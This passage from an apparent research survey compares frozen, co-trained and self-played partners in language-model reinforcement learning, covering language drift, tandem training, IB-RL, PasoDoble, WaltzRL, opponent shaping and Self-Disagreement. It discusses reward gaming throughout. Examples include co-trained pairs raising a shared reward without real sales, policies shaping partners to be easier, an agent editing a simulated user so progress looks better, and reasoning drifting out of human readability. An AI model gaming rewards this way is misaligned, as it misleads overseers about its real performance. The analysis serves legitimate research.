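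| Listener-predicting reranker | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

People understood three of the four speakers better after training with the fixed listener, but the gains were modest, at most 0.06. The joint-listener comparison used 400 human answers per speaker. If the later comparison did too, the standard error of each difference is about 0.03, so the largest gain is only about two standard errors. The results favour freezing the listener but leave the size of the benefit uncertain.

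The fixed listener also predicted human scores less accurately once speakers trained against it. For the direct reranker, the listener's score equaled the human score when the listener was used only for testing, but was 0.07 higher when the listener had also supplied the reward. For the speaker trained on captions and reward together, the gap grew from zero to 0.12. These speakers had learned something specific to this listener that didn't help them with people.

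### Training both models without losing the language

Freezing is not the only way to prevent drift. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, let both models train but repeatedly pass the language on through imitation. The idea comes from research on how human languages change as each generation learns from the last. In the French–English–German game, one cycle works as follows:

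1. Copy the current speaker and listener, called the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together for 4,000 updates to improve the German translation. Their English may begin to drift.
3. Have the teacher speaker translate French captions into English, and train the student speaker to imitate these translations for 200 updates.
4. Hold the student speaker fixed while the student listener trains for 300 updates to translate its English into German. The next cycle starts from these students.

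The short imitation stage is meant to filter out the teacher's oddities, because with so few updates the student should learn regular patterns more easily. Consistent with this, a separate language model usually assigned higher probability to the student's English after imitation than to the teacher's.

| Method | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 29.39 | 15.68 |
| Speaker frozen throughout | 29.39 | 22.02 |
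| Ordinary joint training | 14.50 | 27.11 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 |

On average over five runs, the method kept the English score at its starting level and produced much better German than freezing the speaker did. So, at least in this game, preventing drift does not require a model that never changes. The baseline was again a frozen speaker, so the comparison doesn't show how much freezing the listener would have hurt performance.

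The cycle has to continue throughout training. When Lu and colleagues stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and switched to ordinary joint training, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept improving.

In a small study with 22 participants, people who could see the French original preferred the method's English to the English from ordinary joint training in 88% of comparisons. They preferred it to the English from before the game in 60% of comparisons, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

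A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), compared this method with mixing human translations into the training, much as the negotiation researchers had done with human dialogues. With the human data mixed in, the English remained stable for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly deteriorated. Around the same time, the updates from the human data and those from the game began to pull the weights in opposite directions. Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, but its speaker gave real human translations a lower probability. Combining the two methods by adding human data to the teachers' training gave the best English score.

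### Drift in reasoning that no partner reads

A frozen partner can constrain only the text it reads. Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and training often rewards only the final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, show that the reasoning can then drift even without a second model to share a code with. They prove that rewarding only correct answers puts no upper limit on how far the reasoning can move from human language. Training a model to imitate a fixed distribution of written solutions does impose a limit.

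They also trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. To test how readable the reasoning was, they gave other small models part of it, without the problem, and had them guess the answer the trained model would reach. For the Llama and Gemma models, reasoning learned through reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning learned by imitation. The Qwen model, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no difference.

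The Llama and Gemma runs also drifted in different directions. Models that differed only in their random seed had more trouble following one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after imitation. A model may therefore follow another's reasoning poorly even when both were trained on the same problems.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning, so if people sometimes get a problem wrong and the model never does, the measured drift is infinite even when the model's reasoning is ordinary English. They argue that meaning has changed if the model gives a correct answer after reasoning that people would use to reach a wrong one. Still, the theorem doesn't establish how much accuracy a model would lose in practice if its reasoning had to stay readable.

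### Tandem training

In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) have the policy, which they call the senior, solve each problem together with a frozen and usually weaker model, the junior, which writes part of the reasoning. They call a solution intelligible to the junior if the junior can take over at random points without making it fail. This property, "handoff robustness", requires no list of approved words or definition of clear writing.

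Both models read the problem and the solution so far, and each proposes the next token, but only one model is active at a time. If the active model's token would continue the current word, the program adds it. If it would begin a new word, the program tosses a fair coin to choose which model is active next, then adds that model's token. The active model changes every two words on average, and the chance that the same model writes all of a given ten-word stretch is 1 in 512. The senior therefore rarely gets to finish a line of reasoning that the junior would derail.

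The reward depends only on whether the joint solution reaches the correct answer. In the main experiments, the update made correct solutions more likely and discarded incorrect ones.

The senior was Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the GSM8K dataset, from which it had learned to repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets. The junior was the general chat version of the same model, which does not use this notation. Before tandem training, the senior solved 39% of the test problems and the junior 24%. Within 20 updates, the share of the senior's solutions containing the notation fell from 99% to 0%, and the senior still solved 33% of the problems working alone.

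In a control run, West and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning method but let the senior write every solution alone. The notation stayed at 99%, so reinforcement learning by itself did not remove it.

However, the reward may not explain the whole change. The main runs did not use loss masking, so whenever a joint solution was correct, the update also trained the senior to reproduce the junior's words. The senior may have lost some of the notation by imitating the junior. In later runs, the researchers cut the weight on the junior's tokens to a fifth, and the notation still disappeared. This makes imitation a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

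In the main experiment, the senior's accuracy kept falling, to about 30%. The control run lost accuracy too, and West and colleagues suspected that training only on successful solutions favoured easy problems. In the same later runs, they also penalised incorrect solutions, and the senior's accuracy stayed at around 40%.

In other experiments, the junior received its instructions and problems in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, while the senior still received them in English. The senior switched from English to the junior's language within 80 updates for Bulgarian and within 50 for the other three. This is strong evidence that a policy adapts to a fixed partner. It also shows that what counts as intelligible depends on the partner. A senior that answers an English question in Bulgarian has become easier for that junior to follow, but harder for most people who ask in English.

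The notation and the choice of language were also unusually easy to measure. A program can count angle brackets or identify Bulgarian, but it could not have detected the private meaning of "Mike has a hat". Llama-2-7B is far weaker than current models, and the experiments covered only grade-school math. They did not test whether the senior's solutions were easier to follow for people, or for models other than the training partner.

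In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to competition mathematics with a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The junior was a copy of the senior, frozen before training. They trained the senior with GRPO and masked all of the junior's tokens, so the senior could not learn by directly imitating them.

This set-up allows a direct comparison of the same frozen model as a partner and as the anchor of a KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in at least one of four attempts, averaged over four problem sets. In the joint test, the models took turns writing whole reasoning steps.

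| Training method | Senior alone | With the junior | Share of solo score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.6 | 52.4 | 94.3% |
| GRPO with a weak KL penalty | 55.2 | 52.1 | 94.3% |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 50.2 | 49.2 | 98.0% |
| Tandem training | 54.9 | 54.7 | 99.8% |

The strong penalty kept the senior compatible with the junior mainly by limiting the senior's ability. Tandem training preserved nearly all of that ability, and performance barely dropped when the junior joined in. Tandem training's lead over plain GRPO in joint work is small, but it was statistically significant on the three problem sets that Jiao and colleagues tested together.

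Whether tandem training made the reasoning easier to read is less clear. The junior could predict the senior's reasoning more easily after tandem training than after GRPO, with an average surprise of 0.118 nats per token against 0.129. But the GRPO model had trained for 200 steps and the tandem model for only 120. At step 120, the GRPO model's average was 0.114, slightly better than the tandem model's, although it solved fewer problems and kept only 95.2% of its score in joint work.

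The test partner was the same junior as in training, so these results don't show whether the senior would work as well with another model or a person. A good joint score doesn't prove that the junior understood the senior's steps, either. Jiao and colleagues point out that the pair may also succeed because one model corrects the other's errors, or because each does part of the reasoning independently.

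## The case for training the partner as well

The main argument against freezing the partner is that the policy learns to exploit the partner's weaknesses. In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the narrow range of behavior that language models show when they play users. A simulator tends to repeat its most typical response, and the policy learns a few tactics that work on that response. Those tactics work poorly on other simulators and on people.

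A fixed partner can also leave the policy with nothing more to learn. Under GRPO, a group of rollouts that all earn the same reward has no effect on the weights. Suppose each group has four rollouts that either succeed or fail. If the policy succeeds half the time, 87.5% of groups contain both outcomes. If it succeeds 95% of the time, only about 19% do. A partner that becomes harder to deal with as the policy improves would keep more groups useful.

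### How IB-RL trains both roles

Wang and colleagues built isolated bilateral reinforcement learning (IB-RL) on this idea. In their telesales task, a seller phones a potential car buyer and asks to add them on WeChat, a messaging app. The seller doesn't know the customer's full budget or concerns. Two models with separate weights play the roles, both already fine-tuned for the task. Training then repeats these steps:

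1. Choose the pairing. With probability 0.7, each role faces the other's current version. With probability 0.2, the seller faces an older customer from a pool of saved checkpoints, and with probability 0.1, the customer faces an older seller.
2. Run several calls for the same scenario and give each role its own reward. A fixed judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scores the seller mainly on the outcome and the customer on realistic behaviour and sensible decisions.
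3. Standardise the seller's rewards using only the seller's rewards, and the customer's using only the customer's.
4. Mask the loss so that each model learns only from its own words. The old checkpoints don't learn at all.
5. Update the two models with separate optimisers. The customer updates half as often as the seller and at a tenth of the learning rate.

An invented example shows the purpose of step 3. Over four calls, the seller receives rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and the customer receives 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The seller's average is 0.3, so the update should encourage the call worth 0.5. But the average of all eight rewards is 0.55, and an update that used it as the baseline would discourage even the seller's best call. When Wang and colleagues pooled the rewards this way, the seller's success rate in the final test fell from 89.6% to 78.8%.

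Giving both models the same reward did far more damage, and success fell to 38.0%. The pair settled into conversational patterns that raised their shared reward without producing real sales. This failure is related to the language drift in other co-trained pairs.

In another run, the researchers removed both the checkpoint pool and the staggered updates. The seller's reward collapsed after about 25 iterations as its calls turned into repetitive templates, and they stopped the run at iteration 39 of 90. Because they removed both at once, the run doesn't show which matters more.

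IB-RL trains only the partner that speaks. The telesales judge stays fixed, and in the negotiation task a program calculates the reward from the final deal, so the method doesn't raise the separate problem of updating a judge.

### Measuring the static-counterpart mismatch

In symbols, the static-counterpart mismatch is the drop in average reward from the training partner $\phi$ to the partners $\phi'$ that the policy will meet in use:

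$$\Delta_{\text{mismatch}}=J(\theta,\phi)-\mathbb{E}_{\phi'}\big[J(\theta,\phi')\big]$$

Wang and colleagues prove that the same quantity equals a covariance over the dialogues $\tau$ that the policy has with its training partner:

$$\Delta_{\text{mismatch}}=\operatorname{Cov}\big(R(\tau),\,1-\bar w(\tau)\big)$$

Here $\bar w(\tau)$ is the average probability of the partner's replies in $\tau$ under the new partners, divided by their probability under the training partner. The mismatch is positive when the policy's highest-reward dialogues are less likely with new partners.

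For example, suppose half of a negotiator's training dialogues earn a reward of 0.9 because the partner gives in to a repeated demand, and new partners are only 0.2 times as likely to reply that way. The other half earn 0.5 through ordinary bargaining, and new partners are 1.8 times as likely to give the replies in those dialogues. The average reward is 0.70 in training and 0.54 with new partners, a mismatch of 0.16. The formula doesn't show that freezing the partner causes a mismatch, since an easier training partner also produces one.

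The negotiation task is the game from *Deal or No Deal?* in which two players divide books, hats and balls. The table covers the 9-billion-parameter policies. The estimated average reward is the share of games that ended in a deal multiplied by the share of the total value that the policy secured in those deals. This estimate leaves out a small training penalty for invalid moves.

| Policy | Deals with training partner | Deals with GLM-5.2 | Deals with DeepSeek V4 Pro | Reward with training partner | Reward with new partners | Mismatch |
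|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with frozen Qwen-3.5-9B | 89.7% | 79.4% | 59.6% | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Trained with frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% | 88.4% | – | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| IB-RL, first agent | 97.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 0.55 | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| IB-RL, second agent | 97.4% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.19 |

With the two new partners, the policy trained against frozen Qwen reached deals about 20 percentage points less often on average, and its reward fell by about two thirds. It had taken 76% of the available value from Qwen, but it took only 36% in its deals with GLM-5.2 and 32% in those with DeepSeek.

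The policy trained against frozen DeepSeek lost almost nothing and closed slightly more deals with GLM-5.2. So a frozen partner doesn't always produce a large mismatch, and the choice of partner matters a great deal. Against a copy of itself, this policy reached agreement in only 46.2% of games, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned DeepSeek's habits. But the low rate might also have an ordinary explanation, since two tough bargainers can fail to agree. The IB-RL agents also did worse against their own copies, dropping from 97.4% to about 71%.

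Deal rates alone can also exaggerate the problem. The 4-billion-parameter policy trained against frozen Qwen made far fewer deals with new partners, but its estimated reward fell only from 0.23 to 0.21. It had closed many deals on poor terms with its training partner.

The better argument for co-training is the reward that its policies earn with new partners. Paired with GLM-5.2, the two larger IB-RL agents averaged 0.56 and 0.63, compared with 0.52 for the policy trained with frozen DeepSeek. Neither IB-RL agent had a frontier model as a training partner. But the second one earned much more with its own partner than with others, so co-training can also produce skills that work best within the pair.

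### Selling cars to a customer who learns

In the telesales test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 played 500 customers, and each seller called every customer three times. Wang and colleagues mainly report the share of customers who agreed at least once, but also the shares who agreed at least twice and all three times. The average of these three shares is the success rate per call.

| Training of the seller | At least one success in three calls | Success per call | Hallucination rate |
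|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, before reinforcement learning | 62.8% | 29.9% | 2.5% |
| 9B, frozen Qwen customer | 78.8% | 42.9% | 13.5% |
| 9B, frozen DeepSeek customer | 84.6% | 52.9% | 9.9% |
| 9B, three frozen customers | 64.2% | 31.5% | 8.5% |
| 9B, IB-RL | 89.6% | 58.9% | 8.5% |
| 4B, before reinforcement learning | 4.8% | 1.6% | 10.3% |
| 4B, frozen Qwen customer | 37.2% | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| 4B, frozen DeepSeek customer | 22.4% | 9.1% | 25.5% |
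| 4B, IB-RL | 53.4% | 22.9% | 28.6% |

IB-RL did best at both model sizes, beating the best seller trained with a frozen customer by 5 points at 9B and 16 points at 4B. The differences are statistically significant, but the tests account only for variation among customers and calls, not for variation between training runs.

The smaller IB-RL seller also made more unsupported claims, with a hallucination rate of 28.6%, compared with 9.7% for the seller trained with a frozen Qwen customer. A customer who doesn't know a car's history can't catch a false statement about it, so training the customer may do little to discourage such statements. At 9B, the IB-RL seller hallucinated less than either seller trained with a single frozen customer, but more than the model did before reinforcement learning.

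Training with three frozen customers, played by DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen-3.5-122B, barely helped. Wang and colleagues suspect that lessons from the three customers interfered with one another, and conclude that a variety of frozen partners doesn't replace one that changes gradually. One result with one set of customers is limited support for such a general conclusion.

Yu and colleagues found that varying the simulator's replies more can help even when its weights stay fixed. Their method, Verbalized Sampling, has the simulator write out a range of possible replies with probabilities and then draws one of them. This improved success with held-out partners by up to 9%. Training the policy alongside a population of learning simulators improved it by up to 14%, so a good part of the benefit in these experiments did not require training the partner.

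### A partner that writes the questions

Mathematics provides a cleaner test because researchers can evaluate the policy without its partner. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains two models with a method called PasoDoble. A Proposer reads a passage of mathematical text and writes a question with an answer. A Solver then attempts the question several times and is rewarded for matching the Proposer's answer.

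The Proposer gets a larger reward for questions that are harder for the Solver. If the Solver matches the answer key in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, the reward is $1.1-p$, plus a small bonus if the question is unlike the Proposer's recent ones. The reward is zero if $p$ is 0.2 or lower, because when the Solver almost never matches the answer key, the key is often wrong. The reward is also zero for questions that are too repetitive.

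To see what training the Proposer contributes, the researchers froze the Proposer and trained only the Solver. The scores below are average accuracies on six mathematics tests. The starting scores were measured after an initial round of fine-tuning.

| Model | Start | Frozen Proposer | Trained Proposer | Share of the gain kept with a frozen Proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.0 | 9.1 | 12.1 | 51% |
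| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.1 | 21.6 | 22.6 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.2 | 24.0 | 26.8 | 64% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.6 | 36.1 | 38.3 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.2 | 32.7 | 33.8 | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.5 | 46.8 | 51.2 | 55% |

All six Solvers did better with a trained Proposer than with a frozen one. The improvement can't come from having an easier partner, because the Proposer takes no part in the tests. Still, training with a frozen Proposer produced at least half of each gain. The partner also doesn't need to change at every step. When the two models took turns training, with one held fixed while the other trained, Qwen3-1.7B reached 39.6 and Qwen3-4B reached 50.3, close to the scores from training both at once.

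PasoDoble's answer key comes from a model that is still in training, a weakness IB-RL avoids. Zhang and colleagues checked samples of the Proposer's questions against answers from GPT-5 Mini. The answer keys matched for about 73% of the questions used to train the Solver, but for only 31% of those the 0.2 threshold rejected. The filter helps, but it relies on the Solver's answers matching the Proposer's. Both models start from the same base model, so some shared mistakes probably get through.

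*SCOPE* (2026) trains two models on tasks without a single correct answer. One model writes tasks based on documents, and the other answers them. According to the project page, EdinburghNLP's *Data-free self-play · open-ended RL*, only the judge is frozen, and it writes the marking criteria and grades the answers. The task-writer's reward is highest when the other model meets half the criteria, which is when answers vary most in quality.

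### A simulated user that another model edits

A partner can also change during training without learning from a reward. While the policy trains in *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the coding agent Claude Code reads conversations and logs, then edits the simulated user's rules and prompts. It can also change the rewards and training settings, or fix bugs.

In ColBench, the policy asks a simulated colleague about missing requirements and then writes code. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.600 on the stricter success measure, compared with 0.200 for the same model with ordinary training and 0.439 for the best earlier method. A fixed GPT-4o-mini played the colleague in these tests, so an easier test partner can't explain the improvement.

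It is less clear that the improvement came from changing the user. In a separate comparison without the coding agent's other changes, training with a language-model user scored 0.200, a rule-based user 0.177 and an even mix 0.213, but these differences are small enough to be noise. In the two full runs that Cai and colleagues analyse, that mix never changed, and the agent reversed several of its other edits to the user. One fix was to a counter that had been leaving 41% of conversations stuck. The overall result supports maintaining the training set-up during a run, but provides little evidence on whether changing the user helps.

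The log also shows how editing the partner can make progress look better than it is. When the agent let the simulated colleague reveal three facts per reply instead of one, some replies gave away the reference solution. After the agent made the colleague volunteer information more often, one measure of success rose, but the share of turns in which the policy asked a question fell from 40% to 26%. The agent reversed both changes.

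### Paying a model to improve another model's reply

In WaltzRL, the partner's response to advice determines the policy's reward. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted a chatbot that would avoid harmful answers without refusing harmless requests. A conversation agent drafts a reply. A feedback agent labels the draft as unsafe, as an unnecessary refusal, or as fine. If the draft isn't fine, the feedback agent also writes advice, and the conversation agent revises its reply once.

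A fixed safety classifier, WildGuard, supplies the verdicts behind the reward. A reply scores 1 if it is safe and not an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. With $c_0$ for the draft and $c_1$ for the revision, the feedback agent earns

$$R_{\text{feedback}}=0.65\,\big(R(c_1)-R(c_0)\big)\,L+0.25\,L+0.1\,F$$

where $L$ is 1 if its labels match the verdict on the draft, and $F$ is 1 if its output has the right format. If it labels the draft as fine, there is no revision, and the improvement counts as zero.

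Training has two stages. In the first, the conversation agent is frozen, and the feedback agent learns to label drafts and give useful advice. In the second, both agents train, and the $0.25\,L$ term is dropped because most drafts are good by then, and the feedback agent could collect that reward by labeling nearly every draft as good. WildGuard stays fixed throughout.

The second stage reduced harmful answers to adversarial requests from 11.7% to 4.6%, and unnecessary refusals from 35.1% to 9.9%. But it was also the first stage in which the conversation agent was trained. Training that agent alone, with no feedback agent, gave 13.2% harmful answers and 11.9% unnecessary refusals. Training both agents gave better results than either the first stage or the conversation agent alone, but the experiments don't include a trained conversation agent with a frozen feedback agent, so we can't tell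 how much of the benefit required both to learn.

A reward for improvement can encourage bad first drafts. A draft that scores 0 and a revision that scores 1 earn the full bonus, while two good replies earn nothing. WaltzRL avoids the direct form of this problem because the conversation agent writes the draft but never receives the improvement reward. The method trains this agent on either its first or last reply from each rollout, chosen at random, and rewards that reply on its own merits. A bad draft therefore earns 0 if it is chosen, and the update doesn't reinforce it if the revision is chosen instead. Consistent with this, the reward for first drafts rose during the second stage.

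The formula does not adequately penalise false alarms. Zhang and colleagues intend to penalise advice that makes a reply worse, but a good draft receives advice only if the feedback agent has labelled it wrongly, and the wrong label makes $L$ zero, which cancels the penalty. In the first stage, a false alarm still loses the 0.25 for a correct label, but in the second it goes unpenalised. Label accuracy hardly changed between the stages, so this may have done little harm in practice.

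The feedback agent would still get more reward over a long run if the conversation agent kept writing bad drafts. It can't change an existing draft, but its advice affects what the conversation agent learns and therefore its later drafts. The main objection to training the partner is that the policy can shape a partner that learns.

### How one learner can shape another

*LOQA* (2024) defines opponent shaping as steering another agent throughout its learning. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, developed a method called LOLA that does this on purpose. Write $J_1$ for the policy's average reward and $J_2$ for the partner's. An ordinary learner improves $J_1(\theta,\phi)$ as if the partner's weights $\phi$ were fixed. A LOLA learner tries to improve its reward after the partner's next update:

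$$J_1(\theta,\phi+\Delta\phi),\qquad \Delta\phi=\eta\,\nabla_\phi J_2(\theta,\phi)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the partner's learning step. For small steps, this adds a term to the ordinary gradient for $\theta$:

$$\eta\,\big(\nabla_\phi J_1\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\nabla_\phi J_2$$

The first factor is how much the policy would gain from each change in the partner. The second is how the policy's behaviour changes the direction in which the partner learns. Together they favour behaviour that teaches the partner to be more useful to the policy. Freezing the partner sets $\eta$ to zero and removes the term.

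In an invented example, a negotiator offers a sweetener of size $\theta$, and $\phi$ is how readily its partner gives way. The negotiator's reward is $\phi-\theta^2$, so a larger sweetener lowers it. The partner's reward is $\theta\phi$, so the partner gains from giving way only if there is a sweetener. An ordinary learner offers nothing. A LOLA learner takes into account that the partner's learning will raise $\phi$ by $\eta\theta$, so it maximises $\phi+\eta\theta-\theta^2$ and offers $\theta=\eta/2$. With $\eta=0.4$, it gives up 0.04 of reward now to gain 0.08 once the partner has learned to give way more.

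Shaping can benefit both sides. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect, two ordinary learners usually ended up defecting. Two LOLA learners learned to play tit-for-tat, cooperating when the other had cooperated. LOLA also earned more than an ordinary learner, which gives each side a reason to use it. But *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA assumes the other side is an ordinary learner, which is false when both sides use LOLA.

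The worry in dialogue training is that a policy might teach its simulated user to be easily persuaded. IB-RL, PasoDoble and WaltzRL omit LOLA's extra term. Each of their updates treats the other model's current behaviour as given, so none directly rewards a model for changing what its partner learns.

### When a hidden incentive starts to matter

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* explains why leaving the term out may not be enough. The paper calls a change in a system's inputs "auto-induced" if the system's behaviour caused it. An incentive to cause such a change is *present* if the change would improve performance. It is *hidden* if the learning method doesn't lead the system to act on it, and *revealed* if it does. In co-training, the incentive to make the partner easier is present, but ordinary updates mostly hide it.

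A small change to the training procedure can reveal an incentive to influence future rewards. In one experiment, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move and is meant to maximise only the current round's reward. Defecting raises the reward in the current round, while cooperating raises it in the next. With ordinary policy training, the agent learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of the agents then cooperated, because selection favoured learners whose earlier choices had raised their later rewards.

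Developers make similar selections when they compare runs, settings or checkpoints. If they keep the policy that gets the highest reward with its co-trained partner, they may select one that has made its partner easier, even though no single update rewarded that. EAU's coding agent also works across many updates, and it can edit the simulated user directly. The automatic checks require a high success rate before the agent makes training harder, but not before it makes training easier.

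The paper's proposed remedy is context swapping, which rotates learners among copies of the environment so that a learner doesn't benefit from changes it caused. This worked in the small tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

### Which safeguards answer the objection

Separate rewards, the central feature of IB-RL, prevent collusion but not shaping. LOLA works by changing what the partner learns from the partner's own reward, so it needs no shared reward. Loss masking doesn't prevent shaping either, because the partner still learns from conversations that the policy influenced.

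The content of the partner's reward offers more protection. The telesales customer loses reward if it gives in unrealistically, and the negotiating partner loses reward if it accepts a bad deal. A policy would have to overcome these penalties to make either partner easier to persuade. PasoDoble's Proposer similarly earns less when its questions become easier. These protections depend on the quality of the reward, and a customer that has learned to satisfy the realism judge could still be too easy to persuade.

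IB-RL's checkpoint pool reduces the seller's incentive to shape the customer in a way that resembles context swapping, since the seller sometimes faces customers that its recent behaviour hasn't influenced. The customer's slow updates also reduce this incentive, because the benefit of shaping grows with $\eta$, but neither measure removes it.

Tests with outside partners can detect a policy that succeeds only because its own partner has become easier. Wang and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues all use them. PasoDoble's mathematics tests serve the same purpose because the Solver works alone in them.

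Wang and colleagues also tested successive versions of the IB-RL seller on a fixed customer model that hadn't gone through reinforcement learning. The seller's success rate rose early in training and then fell, while a seller trained with a frozen customer improved and then levelled off. The researchers take the decline as a sign that the IB-RL seller was adapting to its changing customer instead of memorising a fixed one. The decline also means that some of what the seller learned later didn't help with the older kind of customer, although the seller did well with GPT-5.5.

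It is also unclear why the second IB-RL agent in the negotiation results earned 0.79 with its own partner but 0.60 with others. It may have shaped its partner, or the two may have adapted to each other. Pairing the final agent with earlier checkpoints of its partner would show when the advantage appeared and how much of it depends on changes in the partner.

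## The case for using the current model in both roles

In the third option, the current policy also plays the partner under a different prompt, and the partner's turns earn no reward. Abbasloo and Cheng argue for this arrangement. Their method, Self-Disagreement, trains a model to defend or revise its answers by having it raise objections to them. In their view, the objector has to match the policy's ability. If the objections are too weak, the policy can dismiss them all, and if they are too strong, it does best by always giving in. Either way, it doesn't learn to tell a sound objection from an unsound one. A separate objector may match the policy at first but not later, while one that shares the policy's weights changes with it. There is also no second model to choose or run during training.

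### How Self-Disagreement works

The same model writes all four parts of a training exchange:

1. It answers a question that has a known correct answer.
2. In a separate conversation, it argues against that answer, even if the answer looks right, and reaches an answer of its own. The prompt contains the question and the first answer, but not the correct one.
3. Back in the original conversation, it reads the objection and rules on whether the objection's answer is correct.
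4. It gives a final answer, which may be the first answer, the objection's or a new one.

The current model writes the objection, but the objection's tokens are left out of the loss. A program checks the ruling and the policy's two answers. A correct first answer earns a reward of 1, and a correct ruling earns 0.4. A correct final answer also earns 1, or 2 if both the first answer and the objection were wrong. The policy loses 0.5 if it abandons a correct answer or is still wrong after a correct objection. The table shows the totals when the ruling agrees with the final answer.

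| First answer | Objection's answer | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 2.4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2.4 |

GRPO then compares eight exchanges on the same question. Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B this way, using only questions that the starting model got right between 5% and 60% of the time.

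### Fewer surrendered answers, with a cost

On 327 other questions, the test paired each Self-Disagreement model with 17 challengers: 15 outside models, the frozen starting model and the trained model itself. Three ordinary versions of each model served as comparisons. One was trained only to answer accurately, one to revise its own answer, and one to judge its own answer before answering again. Against 11 of the strongest challengers, the Self-Disagreement models abandoned correct answers less often than these versions did, by an average of 25.3 percentage points for Qwen and 36.1 for Gemma.

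A model could get this result by keeping its first answer regardless of the objection. To check for this, Abbasloo and Cheng gave every model the same first answers and objections, all taken from the starting model's exchanges with the 17 challengers. They looked at the cases where exactly one side was right.

| Model and training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right objection | Mean of the two |
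|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 53.4% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen, accuracy only | 51.7% | 85.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen, Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 58.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma, before training | 24.8% | 93.2% | 59.0% |
| Gemma, accuracy only | 22.3% | 94.6% | 58.4% |
| Gemma, Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 63.0% | 76.2% |

Both trained models became much more reluctant to change an answer, even when they should have. A model that had only become more stubborn would lose about as much in the second column as it gained in the first. Gemma clearly did better than that. Qwen's mean rose by only 5.1 points, so much of its drop in surrendered answers comes from stubbornness, with a smaller improvement in judgement. That improvement is real, and telling the starting Qwen model to keep its first answer did not reproduce it. Its mean was 70.3% under the strictest of three such instructions.

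### Can an unrewarded objector still go soft?

Abbasloo and Cheng go too far when they say that never rewarding the objections removes "any route by which it could learn to soften its challenges". The reward can still affect the objections in two ways. The first is the drift in the shared weights described earlier.

The second route is through the first answer, which the objector reads. The method trains the first answer on the reward for the whole exchange, and a correct first answer earns 2.4 if the policy keeps it but 0.5 if the policy abandons it. Training therefore favours first answers that draw weak objections, perhaps because they leave out the step that is easiest to attack. Freezing the objector would close the first route but not this one.

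The experiments tested both routes, and neither seems to explain much of the final result. The gains were almost unchanged when the starting checkpoint was brought back as the objector. In the table above, every model defended the starting model's first answers, so the trained models could not have benefited from writing answers that are hard to attack.

It is less certain that the objections stayed as strong. Training made Qwen's accuracy depend much less on which challenger it faced. Its scores against the 17 challengers spanned 11.1 points, down from 26.5. So equal scores against the old and new objectors could mean that their objections are equally good, or that the trained model is now less sensitive to the difference. Giving the trained model's objections to the starting model would help settle this, but Abbasloo and Cheng don't report that combination.

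Their appendices report that over 256,000 training exchanges, the objection reached the right answer 38% of the time when the first answer was wrong, so the policy had real corrections to learn from. When the first answer was right, the objection reached the right answer 43% of the time, thereby agreeing with the answer it was supposed to dispute. A panel of three outside language models judged 67% of the model's objections substantive, not counting any that ended on the original answer, so the objector was not simply agreeing with first answers. But the training figures pool early and late exchanges, so they can't show whether objections weakened during training.

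The policy might also raise its reward by deliberately giving a bad first answer and then correcting it. Abbasloo and Cheng saw this while developing their code. Under their final reward, doing this gains nothing, because a correction earns at most 2.4, the same as being right throughout, and only 1.4 if the objection was right. First-answer accuracy on nine public benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma. The models trained only for accuracy reached 54.1% and 37.0%, so deliberately bad first answers can't have been common.

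### Letting the current policy keep score

Other methods use the current policy only as the scorer. This arrangement did badly in the clarification experiment by Li and colleagues, but good results have been reported for two other methods that use it.

Wang et al. (2026), in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, train agents that search for information over several turns. Their method, IGPO, rewards each turn for raising the policy's own confidence in the correct answer. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) gives the reward as a difference in log-probability between consecutive turns:

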